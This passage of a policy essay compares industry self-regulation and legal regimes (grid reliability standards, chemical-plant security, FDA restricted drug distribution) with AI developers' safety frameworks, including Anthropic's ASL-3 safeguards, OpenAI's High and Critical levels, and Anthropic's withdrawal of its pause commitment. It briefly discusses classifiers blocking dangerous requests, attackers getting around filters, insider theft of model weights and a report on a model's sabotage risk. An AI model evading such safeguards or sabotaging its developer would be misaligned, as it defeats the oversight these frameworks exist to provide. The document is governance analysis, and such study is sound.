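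The law clearly made companies accountable, but the evidence that it made large blackouts rarer is weaker. Transmission companies must now manage the trees near their lines, and no tree has since set off a cascading blackout, in which one failure triggers another across a wide area. The worst outage caused by a tree since then, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and reached only one neighbouring network. First and Faugust acknowledge that the lack of cascades may be luck. Operators' poor awareness of what was happening on the grid contributed to the 2003 blackout, and it contributed again to the 2008 blackout and to another across Arizona and southern California in 2011.

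### Sorting equipment by impact

The standards also cover hacking. FERC approved the first cybersecurity standards in 2008 and ordered 106 changes. The 2008 version let each company use its own method to decide which assets were critical, and most companies that ran power stations reported that they had none. NERC later replaced these judgements with fixed criteria, which sort computer systems by how much damage their failure or misuse could do to the grid.

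| Impact | Examples | Some of the protection required |
|---|---|---|
| High | Systems in the control centres that oversee a whole region | Everything at medium, plus a check at least every 35 days for unauthorised changes |
| Medium | Systems that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more at one power station; systems at 500-kilovolt substations | A guarded network boundary, background checks on many of the people with access, a review of new security updates every 35 days |
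| Low | Other systems that matter to the main grid | Staff awareness, basic limits on physical and electronic access, a plan for responding to attacks |

Suppose a power station has two 800-megawatt units. If one computer system controls both, an attacker who takes it over can disrupt 1,600 megawatts, so the system is medium impact. If each unit has a separate system, an attacker who takes over one can disrupt at most 800 megawatts, so both systems are low impact. Separating the systems cuts the owner's compliance costs, but it also makes the station harder to knock out in a single attack.

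Many small power installations can endanger the grid together even if each is too small to matter alone. At least a dozen NERC reports found that a single ordinary grid fault had made many solar or wind installations cut their output at once. FERC therefore began looking at their combined effect and required more of their owners to register.

An AI regulator could supply the table missing from RAND's scale in the same way, by sorting models according to the harm they could do if stolen. However, a test of Picklock's hacking ability is much less exact than a count of megawatts. Companies should not decide which row their own models belong in.

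FERC can tell NERC to write standards on a new threat without waiting for the industry to notice it. It ordered standards on physical attacks in 2014 and on the security of suppliers in 2016.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began regulating itself to rescue its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main trade association launched a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, and required its members to join.

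The programme had six codes with more than 100 practices in total, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. The codes required companies to work on these areas but set no specific targets. The pollution code, for instance, required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress and sent the result to the association, which offered help to those that were behind. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no company for failing to follow the codes.

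In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this made any difference. They used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

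King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because pounds of pollution are a poor measure of harm. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol had a total of 11. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size and type would normally release that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average of these differences across its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

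Companies that were dirty for their type of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members clean up faster than other companies. The evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

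The study has other limits. Its models explained very little of why some companies improved more than others. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their pollution more carefully, and they may have made progress on things the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted pollution by nearly half, and non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 while members' did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it, which would be an unintended benefit.

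They blame the poor results on the lack of penalties. They argue that the nuclear operators' institute INPO did better partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The finding about who joined should also worry anyone designing a voluntary AI code, because a developer with poor security has a lot to gain from belonging to a respected safety group, especially if nobody checks the developer's claims.

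### A security code for members only

Responsible Care became stricter after the study. Terry Yosie of the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

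The new security code was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Blowing up a tank of chlorine can kill people for miles around, and thieves can make bombs from some other chemicals. The code required members to assess their sites' vulnerability, fix the weaknesses and have outsiders confirm the physical improvements. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, thought the compulsory audits remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to avoid regulation.

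But the code was mandatory only for members. A company that found it too expensive could leave the association or never join, even though its chlorine would be just as dangerous as a member's.

### A federal law with an expiry date

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules in 2007. They applied whether or not a company belonged to a trade association. A site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it, and the department sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. A company could leave the programme by getting rid of enough of the chemical.

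Each site in a tier had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, which were stricter towards Tier 1. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company. One standard was to delay an attacker long enough for help to arrive, which a site might do with stronger walls, more guards or both. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. This flexibility suited an industry with many kinds of site, but inspectors had to judge whether each plan would work, which is harder than going through a checklist. An AI inspector applying RAND's security levels would face much the same problem.

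Congress had meant the 2006 law to be temporary and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On 26 July Senator Rand Paul objected when other senators tried to pass the bill without a full debate, and the Senate soon left for its summer break. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

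The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, immediately lost the power to inspect the more than 3,000 sites the law had covered, require them to report their chemicals, or enforce the security plans it had already approved. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) relays CISA's estimate that each month it was missing 160 inspections and leaving 9,000 names unchecked against terrorist records. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the roughly 100 inspectors had moved to ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offers companies advice.

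CISA held that its voluntary help was no substitute for the law, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023). CISA was defending its own programme, but many of the companies it regulated agreed. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reported the chemical distributors' association's complaint that the law's lapse left companies to face national security threats "on their own".

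CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* still carried the notice that the agency could not enforce the rules in September 2025, more than two years after the lapse. At 160 inspections a month, CISA would have missed about 4,000 by then. The programme's main page, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, is now in CISA's archive and still describes the authority as expired.

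Without CFATS, chemical sites face a mixture of other rules. The Coast Guard regulates security at many plants in ports, and the Environmental Protection Agency requires plans for preventing accidental releases. American Chemistry Council members have their own security code. Other sites can ask CISA for advice but don't have to follow it.

Some security measures outlast the law that required them. When a law expires, a company is unlikely to tear down a fence it has already paid for, but it may cut back on guards, and it cannot check new employees against terrorist records without the government's help. Similarly, if an AI security law expired, hardware that caps outgoing data would probably stay in place for a while, but staff checks and official break-in tests could stop the next day.

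### Why the grid law lasted

The most obvious difference between the two cases is the blackout. Tens of millions of voters had lost power, whereas the chemical law, CFATS, was meant to prevent an attack that had not happened. The blackout helps to explain why the electricity bill finally passed after years of failure. It doesn't explain much about why the electricity law survived, since CFATS still had plenty of support in the House, which backed it by 409 to 1.

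The expiry date explains more, because opponents of CFATS only had to delay a renewal vote until the deadline passed, while opponents of the electricity law would have had to persuade both chambers to repeal it and the president to sign the repeal. Under a temporary law, a regulator can lose its powers because the legislature is busy or quarrelling about something else.

Who wrote the standards probably mattered less to whether the laws survived. NERC's members had drafted the grid standards and had some reason to defend them, but many chemical companies also defended CFATS, which officials had written. The difference would matter more after a lapse. If FERC lost its powers, NERC would still have its standards and experts, and the industry could return to the system it had before 2007, which would be worse than the present law but better than nothing. When CFATS expired, chemical companies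 outside the trade association had no comparable body to fall back on.

There is still a good argument for an expiry date in an AI law, because legislators know that some of what they write will soon be out of date. But they could let particular requirements expire and make the regulator's authority permanent. FERC, the grid regulator, has already removed old rules without going back to Congress. In 2012 it invited NERC to look for requirements that were no longer useful. NERC proposed dropping 34 of them the next year, and FERC agreed.

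## Dangerous medicines: restricted distribution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. It allows some of the most dangerous ones only through restricted distribution, in which doctors, pharmacies and patients must meet certain conditions before a pharmacist hands over the drug. Restricted distribution is a middle option between banning a medicine and selling it on an ordinary prescription, much as trusted-partner access is a middle option between keeping an AI model inside the company and releasing it to everyone. For the acne drug isotretinoin, the FDA relied on advice at first, and a mandatory programme came 18 years after the first full one.

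### Advice that doctors could ignore

The Swiss company Roche began selling isotretinoin in the United States in 1982 as Accutane. It clears severe acne that other drugs have failed to cure, often after a single course of four or five months. It can also cause miscarriages and severe defects of the brain, face and heart if a woman takes it while pregnant, even for a short time. *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History* (Epps, 2023) cites a study that followed 36 such pregnancies, of which 22 per cent ended in miscarriage and 14 per cent in a malformed infant.

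Roche warned about the danger of taking isotretinoin during pregnancy from the start, because animal studies had suggested it. When reports of malformations arrived anyway, the company put the warning in bold, wrote to doctors and sent pharmacies red stickers for the bottles. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006), FDA called for stronger measures in 1988, and Roche set up the Pregnancy Prevention Program. Before prescribing the drug to a woman, a doctor was supposed to get her signed consent, give her a pregnancy test and have her choose two reliable forms of contraception. The package insert called these steps requirements, but a doctor who skipped them could still prescribe the drug.

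In a study that Roche paid for, 99 per cent of women remembered hearing that they must avoid pregnancy, but 36 per cent had not had a pregnancy test before starting treatment. The women had volunteered for the study, so they may well have been more careful than other patients.

In September 2000 the FDA's outside advisers recommended registering every patient and prescriber, and refusing the drug to any woman without a negative pregnancy test. Roche's next programme, which began in 2002, used a yellow sticker instead. The doctor put it on the prescription to certify that the woman had had two negative pregnancy tests and had chosen her contraception, and pharmacists filled only prescriptions with a sticker. But nobody checked that the doctor had done the tests. About 92 per cent of women recalled the sticker, yet 34 per cent of those who could become pregnant had not had both tests. An AI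 regulator that accepted a developer's signed statement about its partners, without checking any of them, could expect similar lapses.

### A registry that can refuse

By then several companies were selling isotretinoin, each with its own safety programme. FDA asked them to build a single, stricter one, called iPLEDGE, which became compulsory on 1 March 2006. It registers wholesalers, doctors, pharmacies and all patients, including men. The manufacturers' group, IPMG, describes the programme's rules in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023).

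Under those rules, a woman who enrolled on 1 March with a negative pregnancy test had to wait 30 days while using contraception or abstaining from sex. She then took a second test in the first five days of her period, for example on 4 April. Her doctor entered the result in the system, and she answered questions about the risks. The pharmacist then requested authorisation from the system and had until 11 April to dispense up to 30 days' supply. If she missed that date, she could not take another test until 23 April. She needed a new test and authorisation every month.

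Pharmacists therefore no longer relied on a sticker, but the system still depended on the information doctors entered. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016) compared the system's records with patients' charts and found so many discrepancies that it questioned whether iPLEDGE worked. People could also avoid the system by buying isotretinoin online without a prescription.

### Did fewer women become pregnant?

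The clearest comparison is *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011), which used the medical records of 8,344 women at one Californian health-care provider, covering the two years before iPLEDGE and the two years after. Pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment. There were only 29 pregnancies in total, so the fall could easily be chance. The results are consistent with anything from a 64 per cent fall in the risk to a 61 per cent rise.

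A bigger study might settle the question, but by the usual formula it would need about 70,000 courses under each programme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of a quarter. The Californian study had 9,912 altogether. AI regulators will have the same trouble with any rare harm, because a limit can work for years without producing enough data to prove it.

Canada offers an uncertain comparison. Its programme calls for similar tests and contraception, but nobody monitors whether doctors comply. IPMG cites an estimate of 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 Canadian patients during treatment, against fewer than one per 1,000 in recent years of iPLEDGE. The manufacturers have an interest in that contrast, and the Canadian data can be read very differently. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports that the same study counted between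 186 and 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses, depending on the definition of pregnancy, and 1,473 when researchers followed the women for up to 42 weeks. The table converts these counts into rates per course.

| Programme | Check before the pharmacist dispenses | Women who missed tests | Pregnancies per 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche's programme of 1988 | None | 36 per cent had no test before treatment | 3.4 in one study, 2.8 in a later one |
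| Roche's programme of 2002 | The doctor's sticker | 34 per cent of women at risk had not had both tests | 3.11 in California |
| iPLEDGE | Authorisation from the central system | No comparable figure | 2.67 in California |
| Canada's voluntary programme | None | No comparable figure | 1.8 to 3.6, or 14.4 with longer follow-up |

Canada's voluntary programme did about as well as iPLEDGE in California on the lower count, but more than five times worse on the higher one. In the United States, the reported rate of pregnancies exposed to isotretinoin generally fell after iPLEDGE began and levelled off from 2011. The fall may have other causes, and MDedge's *iPledge* relays a physician's list that includes longer-lasting contraceptives and doctors growing tired of reporting pregnancies.

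Better and more direct evidence for iPLEDGE comes from its second pregnancy test, which over 16 years found at least 516 pregnancies in women who had passed the first test and were about to start the drug. Some doctors would have found these pregnancies under a voluntary programme too, but the record of the earlier programmes suggests that many would not. Testing does less for women who become pregnant after starting the drug, because by the time a test finds the pregnancy, the drug has already reached the fetus.

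### Thalidomide: limits from the first day

Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative outside the United States from the 1950s, until it turned out to cause severe birth defects. In July 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful skin complication of leprosy. FDA (1998) reported that in controlled trials at least 70 to 80 per cent of patients taking it improved, compared with about 25 per cent of those on a placebo.

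According to FDA's *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785*, the questions to settle before approving thalidomide included whether the drug worked and whether the manufacturer, Celgene, had an adequate distribution programme. Celgene could sell the drug only through that programme. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Thalidomide* lists its conditions, which included registration, consent forms, pregnancy tests and birth control. Patients also had to answer a Slone Epidemiology Center survey about how they were using the drug (*Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)*), whereas Roche's study had depended on volunteers.

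By 1998 FDA already had a working example of the system that isotretinoin patients would get in 2006. The number of people affected probably explains much of the delay. Hardly anyone in the United States was taking thalidomide when Celgene accepted the conditions, and the company could not have sold the drug without them. Isotretinoin had by then been on sale for 16 years, and when iPLEDGE began, pharmacies were filling over 1.4 million prescriptions a year. Attaching conditions to a product is much easier before people depend on it, which is a good reason to settle them before an AI model's first public release.

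### From guidance to a statute

In 2005 FDA published voluntary guidance on plans for reducing the risks of dangerous drugs. Manufacturers had already written plans that included education for doctors and restrictions on distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave FDA the power to require such a plan, known as a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes a description of the result as "more tiered, nuanced controls" in place of a choice between selling a drug and banning it.

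The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lets FDA restrict a drug's distribution only if the drug works but has a serious risk, and FDA would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw it. If the drug is already on sale without such limits, FDA must also find that lighter measures, such as leaflets for patients and letters to doctors, are not enough. If these requirements are met, FDA can choose from six types of condition.

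| What FDA may require | Example |
|---|---|
| Training or certification for prescribers | Doctors register with iPLEDGE |
| Certification for pharmacies and others who dispense | Only registered pharmacies can dispense isotretinoin |
| Dispensing only in certain places | A hospital gives the drug |
| Proof of safe conditions before dispensing | A negative pregnancy test for isotretinoin |
| Monitoring of each patient | Regular blood counts for clozapine, an antipsychotic |
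| A registry of patients | Every isotretinoin patient enrols |

The companies were already using most of these measures when Congress listed them. The law made them available for any drug that met the test.

The manufacturer has the main duties, and may have to monitor the doctors and pharmacies in its programme and get them to improve. The makers of isotretinoin, for example, can audit pharmacies and wholesalers. An AI law could likewise make a developer responsible for the people it gives access to, so the regulator would not have to license each one.

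The statute also requires FDA to keep the conditions in proportion to the risk and to avoid burdening patients unduly, especially those who have life-threatening diseases or live in remote areas. The company has to assess the programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. FDA can demand changes at any time, and the company normally has 120 days to propose them.

FDA used the power broadly at first and has used it sparingly since. *Don't sell out safety*, a 2016 article defending the programmes, counts 222 of them in the early years, of which FDA began to release 145 in 2011. By late 2014 about 75 remained, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, and 39 of those did more than provide information.

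### Delays, and an excuse to refuse rivals

When iPLEDGE started, its call centre could not keep up with calls. Patients who failed to collect their pills within seven days had to wait another 23 days. At first this rule applied even to men and to women who could not become pregnant, but FDA exempted both groups in 2006.

In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new contractor. The old passwords were encrypted and could not be transferred, so doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. Many patients had to wait for treatment, even though none of the safety rules had become stricter. A regulator that makes every user of a product use one computer system needs a plan for when that system fails, particularly if the users are defending hospitals from hackers.

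Some delays are deliberate, such as the 19-day wait after a missed first prescription. The wait detected 12 pregnancies in about five years, which is a real benefit, but its value depends on how many women who weren't pregnant also had to wait. MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reports that most of the FDA's advisers voted in March 2023 to change it.

Restricted distribution can also protect the manufacturer from competition. A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic version needs samples of the original to show that the two match. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but a manufacturer that controls every sale can refuse to supply them and cite safety as the reason. The 2007 act forbade manufacturers to use the limits to block or delay a generic drug's approval, but it did not clearly require them to sell samples. In 2019 Congress gave generic companies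 the right to sue for them. An AI developer could similarly use a security rule to keep out independent researchers who might embarrass it. A law that restricts access to a model should specify from the start who is entitled to access.

### Ending the clozapine programme

Clozapine helps people with severe schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. It can also cause a dangerous shortage of certain white blood cells, which leaves the patient vulnerable to fatal infections. Pharmacies therefore could not dispense it until someone had reported the patient's blood count to a central registry.

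Critics thought the clozapine registry was doing more harm than good. Gilbert Honigfeld, for example, called it one of the main obstacles to patients getting their medicine on time (quoted in Psychiatric Times, *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine*). On 24 February 2025, FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It formally ended the programme on 13 June.

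FDA (2025) concluded that the warnings on clozapine's label were now enough. Studies covering 20 years of data, together with advice from outside experts, had persuaded the agency that doctors understood the danger better than in 1989, when it approved the drug. The drug itself had not become safer. The risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests.

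Isotretinoin's history gives reason to worry about this, since many doctors skipped pregnancy tests when nobody checked. Still, the decision is hard to call reckless, because a delayed prescription matters far more to someone with severe schizophrenia than to someone with acne. The FDA also had decades of evidence about one unchanging molecule, and an AI regulator will rarely have that much evidence about any model.

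### Where a model differs from a medicine

People who ask for an "FDA for AI" are modeling their proposal on an agency that approves products for particular uses. Researchers testing thalidomide could count how many leprosy patients got better. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, works the same way for defenders and attackers.

Doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, and many isotretinoin patients have only mild or moderate acne. The danger to a fetus is the same whatever the drug is prescribed for, so the same pregnancy test still works. A new use of an AI model, however, can create a danger that the checks weren't designed to catch.

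Pills also run out. A patient who gives hers to a friend has fewer left, and the pharmacist can refuse to supply more the next month. A developer that hosts Picklock could set a similar limit by making accounts expire every month unless the customer passes another check. It could not do this with a stolen or downloaded copy, which never expires and can be shared with any number of people.

Finally, almost no one takes isotretinoin to harm a baby. Reminders, consent forms and monthly questions can help a patient who is careless or badly informed, but a criminal who wants Picklock will sign the form and answer the questions correctly. Verifying each customer's identity and logging what they do with the model would be more useful against criminals.

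## AI companies' own safety frameworks and limited releases

AI companies have mostly set their own conditions for releasing a model and judged for themselves whether they had met them, whereas a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. AI companies write their conditions down in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance researchers Williams and Freund.

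A framework is a set of if-then commitments like those in the Carnegie Endowment primer. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and promises safeguards on release and security if a model has it.

### How Anthropic reached AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default until May 2025, when the company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the rules in force at the time.

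A model reached the relevant threshold if it could give people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic asked what such a person could do with full use of the model, some funding and up to a year. It compared this with what the same person could do using the online resources of 2023. Fixing the date stopped newer AI models from raising the baseline.

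Anthropic ran its full tests when a model was clearly more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of smaller improvements. "Clearly more capable" meant a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better techniques as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power and twice-as-efficient techniques would qualify. The testers had to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested versions without the safety training.

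Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. They then shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

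ASL-3 had separate standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard required Anthropic to have several layers of defence. Expert testers also had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from any generally available version. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Trusted users could have a less restricted version if vetting and monitoring made up for the weaker safeguards.

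Anthropic added in a footnote that a model with public weights might be unable to pass these tests, because users can easily remove the safeguards. ASL-3 therefore came close to ruling out downloadable weights without explicitly banning them.

Anthropic's security standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once. It did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by about ten other groups of similar ability. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees for security and related work.

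Anthropic also weakened this standard in the month it took effect. From 14 May 2025, it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic argued that only a few employees could steal a model, and that the real danger was many people using an unguarded one. It considered a general method of beating the filters more likely to cause this. But an employee who steals the weights and posts them online also gives many people an unguarded model.

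If Anthropic couldn't meet ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a whole subject. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

### What the tests could show

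Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it build better classifiers and that it met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it fits Karnofsky's argument that a rule with no legal force can still change what a company does.

The tests were less successful. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

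Anthropic has also broken its own rules in small ways. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic's page on the policy's history still includes this disclosure, along with the company's view that the lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026).

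The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often poor. But a company usually can't rewrite a regulator's rule after breaking it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development.

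Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, would probably be rated High, because it finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks. If it could do this without human help against many well-defended systems, it would be rated Critical.

OpenAI first treated a model as reaching its High level for hacking in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is a fairly good example of a framework limiting internal use. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, a level that allows release under certain conditions, and two days later it began releasing the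 model with restrictions.

Anthropic had no equivalent threshold for hacking. In 2025 it promised only to keep assessing the danger and to consider phased releases. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 edition of its framework no longer mentioned cyber operations. Two months later, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The company could act outside its framework, but readers could not have predicted this decision from it.

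### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British government policy, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its 2023 policy.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them.

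Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second edition of its safety framework widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was firmer than it was.

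On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. The third edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a competitor is close behind and is careless or secretive, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

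The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Danger | Policy of May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, February 2026 | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 for deployment and security | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that users and thieves won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
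| A model helps expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 for both, which Anthropic had not yet defined | Apply ASL-3 protections to more subjects | The same argument for stronger attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| A model speeds up AI research dramatically | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Research on security, central records of AI development, published reports on risk | Security near SL4, and controls that even the chief executive can't get round |

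Anthropic did not remove any protection it already had. It withdrew a promise about stronger protections that it would have needed later.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover. Neither statement is a promise to pause, although employees can quote the second to their managers.

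### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as telling *TIME* that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

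Anthropic gave other reasons. The ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold had been reached. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the security it expected to need was beyond any single company, and it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

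The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. For example, the 2025 policy's threshold for automated AI research required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risks if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

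Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk without waiting for the threshold, so it was not simply avoiding the work. But it was still free to remove a limit just as its models were getting close to it.

The remaining threshold has been hard to define. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, the product of a 4.2-fold increase in computing, a 2.8-fold gain in training efficiency and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35²). In April 2026 the company explained that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough.

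In July Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down. If other sources of progress dried up and AI made up the entire shortfall, AI could be responsible for much of the progress without the model crossing the threshold. The choice is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, but the threshold would miss a company that had become heavily dependent on its own models.

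### The response to the change

Karnofsky, who had earlier made the case for voluntary rules, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that people could easily have got a different impression.

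Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first. A company that had promised to pause would have faced scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to everyone else. They doubt that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

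Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop the promise after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped, but it believed this would have put less careful companies ahead. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would then have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer that it dropped the promise openly and explained why. They add that a company that blames competition ought to push harder for regulation that would bind its competitors.

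Anthropic seems to be in Alder's position when the gain from breaking ranks is large, so a promise to hold back alone is unlikely to last. A promise to match careful competitors is more realistic, but it depends on strong evidence of what those competitors are doing, which inspectors like IAIA's could supply. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to justify their safety and whether their arguments were good enough.

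In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. The reports cover public models and any internal ones the company thinks pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

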